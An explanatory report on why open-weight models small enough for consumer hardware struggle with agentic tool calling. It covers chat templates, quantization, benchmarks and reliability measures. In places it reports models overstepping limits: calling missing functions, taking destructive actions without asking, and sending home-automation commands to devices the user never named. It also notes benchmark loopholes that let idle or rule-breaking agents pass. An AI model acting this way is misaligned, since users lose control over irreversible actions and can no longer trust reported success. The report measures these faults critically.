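# Why open-weight models on consumer hardware are weak at agentic tool calling, and what chat training leaves out

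## What is a tool call, and what has to fit on a consumer machine?

A language model takes in text and produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). It cannot open a file, search the web or run a program by itself. In a *tool call*, the model writes a structured request that names a function and its arguments, and software outside the model executes the request and returns the result. In an *agent loop*, the model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it ends the task. Coding assistants use this loop to find a bug, change several files and run the tests.

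Most people use such assistants through a company's servers. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. Some of these models are small enough for a laptop or a single graphics card, and people have practical reasons to run them there. For example, McNulty and Copeland (2026), in *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*, explain that some clients of their software firm don't allow any code to be sent to an outside AI company.

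Models of this size hold a conversation well and write usable code, but they have a poor reputation as agents. Böckeler (2026) tried them on two Apple laptops for about four weeks and described the results in *Viability of local models for coding*. Tool calls often failed, though the models could usually recover, and the quality of the results was "very hit and miss". She found it hard to say why, because the outcome depended on the model, its compression, the machine and the program around it.

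### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user types "what is in test.txt?" to an assistant that runs on Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from Google. The steps below are adapted from the weather example in Google's developer guide, *Function calling with Gemma 4*, with a file reader in place of the weather service.

The program that runs the agent loop is the *harness*. OpenCode, Pi and Claude Code are harnesses for programming work. The harness starts by supplying a description of every tool on offer, usually in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

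```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Returns the contents of a text file.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string", "description": "The file to read"}
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

A developer writes this text by hand or uses a software library to generate it from the function's code and comments. The model never receives the code, so the description is its only information about the function.

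The *chat template* is the set of rules that turns messages, tool descriptions and tool results into one continuous string, in the exact format the model was trained to read. Gemma 4's template opens with a marker for the system turn, which holds general instructions. The tool description follows between two markers of its own, in a compact notation that begins `declaration:read_file`. The user's turn comes next and contains the question, followed by a marker that opens the model's turn. The string ends there, and the model continues it. The previous generation, Gemma 3, had no reserved place for tools, so Schmid's *Google Gemma 3 Function Calling Example* puts the descriptions in the user's message as ordinary instructions, with a request to wrap any call in a labelled block of code.

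Up to this point software has done everything. Now the model makes its first decision, and produces:

```
call:read_file{path:"test.txt"}
```

One marker before this line opens the tool call, and another after it closes the call. Gemma 4 also uses a special token where the line shows quotation marks. The model then produces a marker that opens a space for the tool's result, and generation stops. These few tokens determine whether the model calls a tool, which one, and with what arguments. Saying that the model "decides" means only that it produced these tokens as the continuation of the string so far. It could instead have produced a fluent sentence guessing the file's contents from its name, and the template would not have prevented that.

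The need for a tool is not always as obvious as it is with test.txt. In another of Google's examples, a user in Seoul asks whether it is a good time for a run. Gemma 4 has a thinking mode, in which it writes out reasoning before it acts, and here it reasons that it should call the weather tool, although the user never mentioned weather. According to Google's guide, this mode makes tool calls much more accurate, but the guide gives no measurements. In a few runs with reasoning off, Böckeler found that her models worked faster and did as well or slightly better, but her trial was small and informal. Neither source is strong evidence about whether reasoning improves tool calling.

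The line that the model produced is still only text. A *tool-call parser*, normally a part of the serving software that runs the model, finds the call in the output and converts it to a standard form:

```json
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "test.txt"}}
```

Google's demonstration does this with two short search patterns and a little code that turns digits into numbers. The patterns work only with Gemma 4, because each family of models learns its own notation in training. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, lists several notations, including the "harmony" format of OpenAI's open-weight models and the XML-like tags of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. If the serving software lacks the right parser, a correct call passes through as ordinary chat text and the harness runs nothing.

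To execute the call, the harness looks up the function named `read_file`, runs it with the path as its argument, and collects the result. Google's demonstration runs whatever function the call names, with a warning that a real application should keep a fixed list of permitted tools. A harness can also ask the user for permission before running the function, or return an error message if the file does not exist. In this example, the file exists and contains a shopping list.

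The harness adds the call and its result to the history, and the template renders the whole history again. The result appears directly after the call, between markers, as `response:read_file{content:"milk, eggs, bread"}`. The model receives the full string, including the tool descriptions and the question, because that string is its only record of what has happened so far.

The model's second decision is whether to answer or call another tool. Here it writes that test.txt contains a shopping list with milk, eggs and bread, and ends its turn. The parser finds no call, so the harness shows the sentence to the user and ends the loop. A simple harness has no other sign of completion, so any reply without a tool call ends the task, whether or not the work is done.

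Reading one file took two passes through the model, and repairing a program may take dozens. The full record of a task, from the instructions through every call and result to the end, is its *trajectory*. Each pass lengthens the string and gives the model another chance to make a bad choice.

### What the memory has to hold

*Consumer hardware* means one machine that an individual might buy, from a computer whose graphics card has 12 GB of memory to a laptop with 128 GB shared by the main and graphics processors. The model's parameters have to fit into memory that the graphics processor can reach. If they do not, Böckeler writes, the program crashes or becomes too slow to use.

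Developers commonly publish parameters at 16 bits each, and at that precision even a mid-sized model is too large for most home computers. Google estimates that the biggest Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, takes about 70 GB. *Quantization* stores the parameters in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4, and at 4 bits the same model takes 17.5 GB. File names include labels such as Q4 or 4BIT to show the precision. The rounding loses information, and how much this affects an agent is a separate question. Some developers try to limit the damage with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the parameters adjust to it. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese software company, observed that in January users were still shrinking models to 4 bits themselves, but by July distributors supplied 4-bit versions from the start.

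The parameters take up a fixed amount of memory, but the *KV cache* grows as the text gets longer. For every token it reads, the model computes intermediate results (the "keys" and "values" of the name) that it will need again for each later token, and the cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and everything in an agent's string counts towards it, including instructions, tool descriptions, file contents and error messages. A laptop may not have enough memory for the full window listed on the model card. Qwen, the model team at Alibaba, gives its 27-billion-parameter model of August 2026 a window of 262,144 tokens. Böckeler got by with about 32,000 on small coding tasks, often had to go up to 64,000, and doubted that her machines had room for much more.

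### Why home machines favour mixtures of experts

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A *mixture-of-experts model* divides much of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Böckeler settled on, has 256 experts and 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token (the "A3B" in its name).

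This design makes generation faster. To produce a token, the machine has to read every active parameter from memory, and on home hardware the read speed is usually the bottleneck. Böckeler's laptops read roughly 300 GB per second. At that rate, a dense model of 17.5 GB can produce at most about 17 tokens a second without further optimization. A mixture of experts with 4 billion active parameters out of 26 billion reads about an eighth as much per token as the dense model. The difference adds up in a loop of many passes, where a slow model may take longer than a user is willing to wait.

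A mixture of experts saves little memory compared with a dense model of the same size. According to Google's guidance for Gemma 4, all 26 billion parameters have to be loaded to keep the model fast, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, and at 4 bits they take 14.4 GB, close to what a dense model of that size would need. This contradicts Böckeler, who writes that a 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts needs significantly less memory than a dense model of the same size. Her own copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was a 22 GB file.

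McNulty and Copeland run both a dense model and a mixture of experts. Their mixture of experts, on a 32 GB gaming card, produces text more than twice as fast as their dense model. Some of that advantage comes from storing its weights at about 4.5 bits each, compared with 8 for the dense model. They use the faster model for everyday work and the dense one for planning and long sessions.

### The models in use in late 2026

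| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Google | 12 | all |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Google | 26 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 | all |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 27 | all |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27 | all |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral | 3, 8 or 14 | all |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 | 3.6 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 | all |
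| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | 26.4 | 3.4 |

The oldest of these is gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, which runs in 16 GB of memory. Google also makes two smaller Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, mainly for phones and similar devices. In July 2026 Classmethod wrote that almost all new local models were mixtures of experts, but two dense models, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer, came out the following month. Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* (2026) presents Muse Glimmer as Meta's attempt to move agents onto people's own devices.

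According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), this newest entry passes each token through its middle layers three times, an unusual design that adds computation without adding parameters to store. Most of its parameters were already in a 4-bit format during training, and the full model takes about 20 GB. The *inkling-2-mini* page of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, recommends a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory.

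Open-weight models vary widely in size, so praise for them as agents may not apply to the ones that fit on a consumer machine. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as Qwen3.8-27B (DataNorth, *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*). Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, which at 4 bits each would fill more than twice the memory of a 128 GB laptop (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reports on a program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model on a machine with 25 GB of memory, but it runs slowly, which is a serious handicap for an agent that needs dozens of passes.

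### How a model learns to reply, and to call

A model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of general text. The result, called a base model, can continue text but has no settled habit of answering questions. All later training is called *post-training*. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. The next step is reward from human preference. People, or models standing in for them, compare two replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The last common step is reward from checked outcomes, where the model attempts a problem, a program tests the result (a sum is right, the code passes its tests), and training reinforces the successful attempts.

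*Represented but misread* (2026) records that OLMo 2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through these stages in this order. The order is a convention, and the developers of Apertus 1.5 8B, a Swiss model, put reinforcement learning before preference training. OLMo 3 7B has one base model and several final versions, including one for explicit reasoning and one for conversation. Two models can therefore have the same size and the same pretraining but behave differently when a harness gives them tools.

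Models also learn the notation for tool calls, and any habit of using it at the right moment, from training. Example conversations can include calls and results, and training can check the outcome of a whole trajectory instead of a single answer. A *chat-tuned model* has had little or none of this training. Its post-training aimed mainly at single replies that people prefer. The label fits some models in the table better than others. Qwen advertises Qwen3.8-27B for its planning and its handling of feedback from tools, and Thinking Machines Lab regards long agentic work as the strength of Inkling 2 Mini.

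## How is the reliability of tool calling measured?

A claim that a model is good at agentic work can rest on very different tests. Some check the text of a single call. Others execute the calls in a simulated environment and check what changed, and a few repeat every task to see whether a success was luck. Models with similar scores on one kind of test can have very different scores on another.

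### Matching a single call

The most common reference point is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). For most single-turn questions, its checker parses the model's call into a syntax tree, with the function's name at the top and the arguments below, and compares the tree with an answer key without executing the call. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, gives an example key for a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. The call has to name `calculate_triangle_area` and pass the values 10 and 5, and it may give the unit as "units" or leave it out. Harder questions offer several functions of which only one fits, or need several calls at once. Experts wrote the "non-live" questions, and users contributed the "live" ones.

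Many small models do well at this. Qwen3-32B, which fits on a good gaming card when quantized to 4 bits, got 96% of the simple Python questions right in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026). But each question ends with the call, so the score doesn't measure what the model would do with the result.

BFCL also includes questions where none of the available tools applies. A model passes by making no call, so a model that can't call tools passes too. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* reports this pattern for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model specialized in formal mathematical proofs. It scored 96% on the non-live questions of this type, compared with 80% for Qwen3-32B, but only 11% on simple Python calls. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) recommends treating such results as outliers.

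Questions with no suitable tool can be balanced with questions where a tool does apply. BFCL has a small set of the latter, on which the prover scored 6%, but according to EvalScope this set doesn't count towards the final score. Training can also improve a model's tool use while making it worse at recognizing when no tool applies. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), fine-tuning raised a small model's multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%, but its score on non-live questions with no suitable tool fell from 88.8% to 75.0%, so judging the training requires both scores. ToolFailBench tests for the opposite fault, answering without a tool that the task needs.

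### Checking the state of the environment

The third version of BFCL, which the Berkeley project Gorilla released in September 2024, added conversations with several user turns. The model works with simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. The 800 conversations are split into four groups of 200. The base group is straightforward, and the long-context group adds a large amount of extra data. In the third group, a function the model needs is missing for one turn, and in the fourth, the user leaves out a necessary detail.

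Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read the checker's code and explain in *CAREFUL-Bench* how it grades a turn. The checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and a reference solution on another. The turn passes if both copies end in the same visible state and the model's results include every result from the reference solution. If the reference solution contains calls and the model makes none, the turn fails.

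This check sensibly accepts different routes to the same result, but it has odd consequences. Extra calls don't lower the score, and a model that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same mark as one that left it alone. A model that asks for permission before a deletion fails, because the user's turns are a fixed script and the question goes unanswered. Kovalenko and Redchych counted 734 turns in the base group's reference solutions. In 322 of them, the reference solution takes a destructive action, such as deleting data, sending a message or spending money, without asking first.

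The checker also fails to catch some bad decisions. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's behaviour with what the situation called for. When a function is missing, the model should say that it can't do the job. The 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2-8b, tuned specifically for tool calls, did so in only 10% of these conversations, yet passed 73.5% of them. In 92% of the misses that the researchers audited, it had called the missing function anyway. BFCL doesn't grade the turn where the function is missing, and it supplies the function on the next turn, so the model can still reach the right final state. Someone who cares only about the finished job may accept that, but the score is rewarding a habit that is bad in an agent with access to a bank account.

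Kovalenko and Redchych tested how much this leniency matters by adding a stricter score, which fails any conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a duplicated write. Under the official rules, the small open model xLAM-2-8b scored 70.1%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, at 64.9%. Under the stricter score, xLAM-2-8b dropped to 53.6% and fell behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, which dropped to 59.1%.

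### The current version and its scores

Version 4 of BFCL added web search tasks and memory tasks; in the memory tasks, the model has to store information and retrieve it later. EvalScope lists the weights: 40% for these agentic parts, 30% for multi-turn conversations, and 10% each for three kinds of single-turn questions (live, non-live, and those where no tool applies). A model that answered every single-turn question correctly but failed everything else would score 30%.

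Multi-turn results are the most useful for comparing consumer-sized models, because two groups measured them independently in autumn 2026. In the table, the September figures are from Zhao and colleagues, and the November figures are from Kovalenko and Redchych. Each figure is the average accuracy over the four groups of conversations.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | September 2026 (%) | November 2026 (%) |
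|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-3b | 3 | 57.8 | 58.1 |
| xLAM-2-8b | 8 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 8 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 39.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 46.8 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 46.3 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 49.6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 51.6 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed | – | 49.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | – | 64.9 |

When the two groups tested the same model, their scores were within about two points of each other. Size explains little of the variation between models, since three models with 8 billion parameters range from about 7% to about 70%. Three of the general-purpose open models score within about five points of GPT-5.4, which appears to contradict small models' poor reputation as agents.

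That reading calls for caution because most of the open models here are at least a generation older than the ones people ran at home in late 2026, and the strongest closed models are missing. Kovalenko and Redchych also ran their open models at 16 bits on a data-centre card, whereas home users mostly run 4-bit versions. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports that the small E4B model from the newer Gemma 4 family passed none of the missing-function conversations before extra training.

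Scores on the agentic parts are much lower. Wizwand's *Tool Use on BFCL Agentic v4 (out-of-distribution)*, a third-party tracker, lists February 2026 results for three Qwen3 models. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 16% on web search and 19% on memory, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions scored 32–34% on web search and about 25% on memory.

Overall scores are harder to compare, because testers often leave parts out. *TOUMAII* (2026) gives Granite 4.1 3B an overall score of 37.8% and lists web search at 1%, although its evaluation excluded web search. The category weights produce that total only if the 1% was counted as a real result. If it was left out, the model must have scored about 22% on non-live questions, which is implausible next to its 77% on live ones. Another tracker, LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4*, lists the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 68.5% overall and the 397-billion-parameter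 version at 72.9%, a small difference for such a gap in size.

### A simulated customer and a database

BFCL's scripted users can't react to the model. In τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra released in June 2024, a second language model plays the customer. The model under test is the service agent for a shop or an airline, with tools for reading and changing a database and a written policy on matters such as refunds. The agent must find out what the customer wants by talking to them. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

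*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended this to telecom support, where the customer also has tools. For example, the agent can switch on roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to explain what to do. GPT-4.1, a closed model, passed 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks but only 34% of the telecom tasks. When the researchers removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools, its telecom score rose by 18 points. Part of the difficulty is therefore guiding another person, which a home user's coding agent seldom has to do.

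Human annotators found that simulated customers made errors in 47% of airline, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom conversations. Most of these errors were harmless, but in 6% to 13% of conversations they made the task impossible, and the failure counted against the agent.

The final database check also has a weakness, because it can pass an agent that does nothing. Some airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty replies. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

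Real models can benefit from the same loophole. Zhao and colleagues ran xLAM-2-8b on τ²-bench, and it passed 46% of the airline tasks without changing the database. In retail, where most tasks require a change, it passed 5.3%. The model has the best multi-turn score in the table above, but its skill at BFCL evidently did not carry over to a conversation with a reactive customer and a policy to follow, although a mismatch between the model and the test software could produce a similar drop.

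Some of the tasks were wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists airline tasks that had ambiguous instructions or conflicted with the stated policy, and some where a programming error made the grader reject correct actions. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* includes corrections to all three domains, many of them from outside audits. Scores from before and after the corrections aren't strictly comparable.

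### One success, or eight in a row

A model that completes a task once may fail it the next time, because it picks each token partly at random. For someone who relies on an agent every day, the important measure is *pass^k*, the probability that the model succeeds on the same task in all of k independent attempts. If the model succeeds on a task 90% of the time, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

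The more familiar *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same model and k = 8, it is above 99.9999%. It is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, as a test suite can for code, but misleading when each attempt sends an email or changes a customer's order.

To estimate both, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and averages over the tasks:

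```
pass^k = mean of  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = mean of  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Suppose a model succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task. For k = 4, there are 70 possible groups, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts include at least two successes. Raising the observed rate of 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

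pass^k depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks, as well as on its average success rate. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks in its newer banking domain on a single attempt, and had a pass^4 of 20.6%. If the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^4 would have been about 2%, so the model must have passed some tasks reliably and failed many others almost every time. *Divergent Paths* (2026) shows this mixture directly. Three models each attempted 200 τ²-bench tasks 50 times. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 tasks had both successes and failures, and the rest had only one or the other.

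A user can work around a consistent failure by giving that kind of task to another model, but random failures are harder to plan for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures consistency separately from success. For a task with success rate p, it scores the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A 90% success rate gives a score of 0.64. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper reports that gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

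### How step errors add up

The same multiplication applies within a single task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the task, the model will succeed with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. To finish 90% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.8% of its steps right. This is the usual explanation for why a model that looks excellent on single calls does badly as an agent.

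A model that can repair its errors is much more likely to succeed. If it errs on 5% of steps but detects and fixes four out of five errors, only one step in a hundred does lasting damage. The effective step success rate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and the chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Under these assumptions, recovering from errors at this rate helps as much as cutting the error rate from 5% to 1%.

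The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier steps, and that any unrepaired error makes the task fail. These assumptions are not quite true. Some tasks are easier than others, so the overall success rate is higher than the formula predicts. If half of all tasks have a 99.9% success rate per step and the other half have 90.1%, the average is still 95%, but the success rate over 50 steps is about 48% instead of 8%. Many errors are also harmless, such as reading the same file twice.

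One error can also cause the next, because a wrong value stays in the text that the model reads on every later pass. The rate of repair also depends on the kind of failure. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that models reacted to 91% of tool failures that came with an error message but to only 59% of plausible wrong results.

Measured success does fall as tasks get longer. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded on almost no tasks that needed more than seven actions. With a 95% success rate per step, the simple formula predicts about 70% success after seven steps, so the measured drop is far steeper. But the longer tasks also combine more faults for the agent to diagnose, so length isn't the only difference.

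### What a final score leaves out

Two models with the same score can fail for different reasons. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) graded the actions and the final answer separately and sorted the faulty runs into five types. Among the six large models they tested, the stronger models mostly failed by leaving out a required call (52–57% of their failures), while the weaker ones more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a useless call. More training on call format would do little to fix omitted calls.

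The benchmark's software can also cause a low score. Phi-4-mini scored zero in every BFCL multi-turn group that Kovalenko and Redchych ran because the benchmark's parser for that model found no calls in its output. They regard the parser as part of what a leaderboard measures.

A model can pass a task despite making failed calls, taking unnecessary steps or breaking rules. Over the 200 base conversations, Qwen3-8B made 178 calls that returned an error, about twice as many as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across the open models, unnecessary steps accounted for 2% to 28% of all the text the models read, which adds waiting time on a slow home machine. On τ-bench, some passing runs also broke rules that the agent was supposed to follow. Zhao and colleagues cite *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) as finding that 27% to 78% of passing runs had a corrupt procedure.

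Chance also affects scores. The airline part of τ²-bench has only 50 tasks. For a model with a true success rate of 60%, a single run over 50 such tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction, so a ten-point lead may be due to chance. Even with the randomness turned down almost to zero, Kovalenko and Redchych saw 22 to 147 of 800 verdicts change between two runs of the same model under practically equivalent conditions.

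To compare two models fairly, a tester should run both on the same tasks in the same harness, repeat each task several times, and report pass^k alongside the average. The report should name the parser and the precision of the weights, since either may explain a low score. It should also include the result of an agent that does nothing. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that such an agent passed 0 of its 397 tasks. Reading a sample of trajectories helps separate the model's errors from errors in the benchmark.

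The tester should also count the tasks on which the verdicts differ, not just compare the averages. Kovalenko and Redchych did this when they added notes on each function's effects to the tool descriptions. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 41.4% to 42.0%. With the notes, the model passed 76 conversations it had failed without them and failed 71 it had passed, a difference that chance easily explains.

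## How large is the gap, and on which tasks?

The best models for consumer machines are about as good as large closed models on tasks that take a single tool call, but most of them fall well behind on long tasks. The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which roughly matched several closed models on one hard benchmark in late 2026 and beat them on another.

### From one call to a long plan

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's closed GPT-5, on 30 tasks split evenly into six tiers. The easiest tier needs no tools, and the second needs one call. The third needs two calls in sequence, with the result of the first used in the next. In the fourth, the right next step depends on what a call returns. In the fifth, the model has to combine several sources and deal with conflicts between them. The sixth and hardest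 tier requires long plans under fixed constraints. One task, for example, is to assemble a bundle of purchases, which takes about eight calls with a limit of ten.

All tasks use the same eight tools, such as `search_records` and `check_constraint`, on a small in-memory database. A run passes only if the model gives the right answer, follows the required sequence of calls, and does nothing forbidden, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. Karmakar and Chatterjee scored 16,542 runs, including some side experiments.

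The table compares GPT-5 with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the open model with the highest overall score. The last column averages the published rates of all 16 open models.

| Tier | Gemma 4 26B A4B (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Average open model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 100.0 | 80.0 | 72 |
| One call | 100.0 | 97.8 | 72 |
| Chain of two calls | 73.3 | 82.2 | 57 |
| Branching | 53.3 | 51.1 | 23 |
| Several sources | 40.0 | 42.2 | 13 |
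| Long planning | 0.0 | 10.2 | 2 |
| Overall | 60.0 | 59.6 | 40 |

Overall, Gemma and GPT-5 are level, with a margin of error of five to six points either way. On a Mac, Gemma took about 16 seconds and cost about 0.2 cents per passed task, compared with 41 seconds and 3.3 cents for GPT-5.

The tie depends partly on how one task was graded. All nine of GPT-5's failures in the no-tools tier came from an incident summary task, where it used technical words that the grader's keyword check didn't recognize. Karmakar and Chatterjee blame GPT-5, because a model with 3 billion parameters usually passed the same check. But keyword matching is a crude way to grade a summary, and counting those runs as passes would raise GPT-5's overall score by about three points.

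The average open model drops most sharply between chains of two calls and branching tasks, from 57% to 23%. Qwen3-14B drops from 84% to 16%, and GPT-5 from 82% to 51%, so branching is hard for large models too. Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked how small a reliable model could be, counting a model only if the lower end of its confidence interval cleared the target. For single calls, a 3-billion-parameter model cleared 80%. On branching and harder tasks, no open model cleared even 60%.

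Long planning is the only tier where GPT-5 was clearly better than Gemma, though GPT-5 succeeded in only 10% of runs. Ministral 3 8B, the best open model on that tier, succeeded in 16%, but that difference is too small to conclude that it is better than GPT-5.

With five tasks per tier, the estimated differences between Gemma and GPT-5 in the three middle tiers have confidence intervals 24 to 35 points wide, so the two models could perform equally well in those tiers or quite differently. The tools are also simpler than real ones, with no files, websites or changing data, which limits how far the results apply.

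Another limit is that Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any model whose tool calls came out as plain text in a preliminary check. Someone who installs such a model at home gets an agent that doesn't work, so home users may do worse than the results suggest.

GPT-5 is also an old model to compare against. It came out in August 2025, and several newer generations have overtaken it, so a model that matched it in May 2026 was about nine months behind the frontier. That fits an August 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best models for a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months for the best open-weight models of any size, most of which are far too large for a home machine.

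Both estimates may understate how far the open models lag. Epoch AI itself warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for. It concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although faults at the companies hosting the open models may account for some of the difference.

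### Size is a poor guide

In Karmakar and Chatterjee's results, larger models did not always do better. Ministral 3 14B passed 24% of single-call runs, while the 8-billion-parameter version passed 84%. Qwen3.5 2B did better than the previous-generation Qwen3-32B on two-call chains, branching and combining sources. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of single-call runs but only 16% of two-call chains. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that a mismatch with the tool-call template caused this low score, so it may be a poor measure of the model's ability.

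*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, compares its 7-billion-parameter model with Qwen3.5-9B. The two are almost level on version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard, at 67.0% and 65.7%, but they score 25.8% and 7.0% on the banking tasks of τ³-bench, where the model has to serve a simulated customer. The K2 model also beats Nemotron 3 Ultra on these tasks, which has 550 billion parameters and scores 14.2%. The K2 team was testing its own model, so the results call for some caution, but the differences are large. The team had put agent trajectories into the training data well before post-training, which may be one reason for the result.

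Within a model family, the larger model usually does better. *MyPCBench* (2026) gave models 184 tasks on a personal computer, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 7.6% of them perfectly, compared with 2.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model's partial-credit score fell from 20.2 to 7.0 when it could use a command line as well as the screen, even though the extra tool should have made the work easier.

### Single calls in a working system

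*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) studies a home-automation system in real use. Its software splits each request among five kinds of model call. The first decides whether the user wants a device switched, an automation or something else. Another classifies requests about the system itself, such as listing its devices. A third turns a command into instructions for particular devices. The last two plan longer automations and write their Python code.

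The researchers tested seven small open models and two closed ones on 280 cases from a household and an office. The open models ran at 4 bits on a small desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. In the device control cases, an extra action counted as a failure. About a third of those requests named a device that the building didn't have, so the right response was to do nothing.

| Model | Intent (%) | Request type (%) | Device control (%) | Planning (%) | Code (%) | All cases (%) |
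|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61 | 79 | 62 | 30 | 36 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86 | 89 | 96 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 | 91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 | 95 |

Gemma 4 26B A4B did significantly worse than the closed models only on calls that involved writing code. It got 40 of 50 cases right, compared with 47 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50 for Claude Sonnet 5. Most of its errors involved functions specific to this system, such as one that collects recent sensor readings. It did as well as the closed models on code that was mostly ordinary Python.

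The models may still differ on the other tasks, even though the differences there weren't significant. In device control, Gemma and Sonnet disagreed on only five cases, but Sonnet was right in all five. Gemma's 95% on this task is still a good result for a 4-bit model, because the prompt lists every device in the building and is over 20,000 tokens long.

An average score can hide opposite faults. Qwen3.5 4B returned an empty list of actions for 56 of the 77 requests it should have carried out, which is why it scored below Qwen3.5 2B. The 2B model acted on two thirds of the impossible requests, and Gemma 4 E2B acted on 87% of them. Most of the unwanted commands went to real devices that the user hadn't asked for, which could be a security risk if the device is a door lock.

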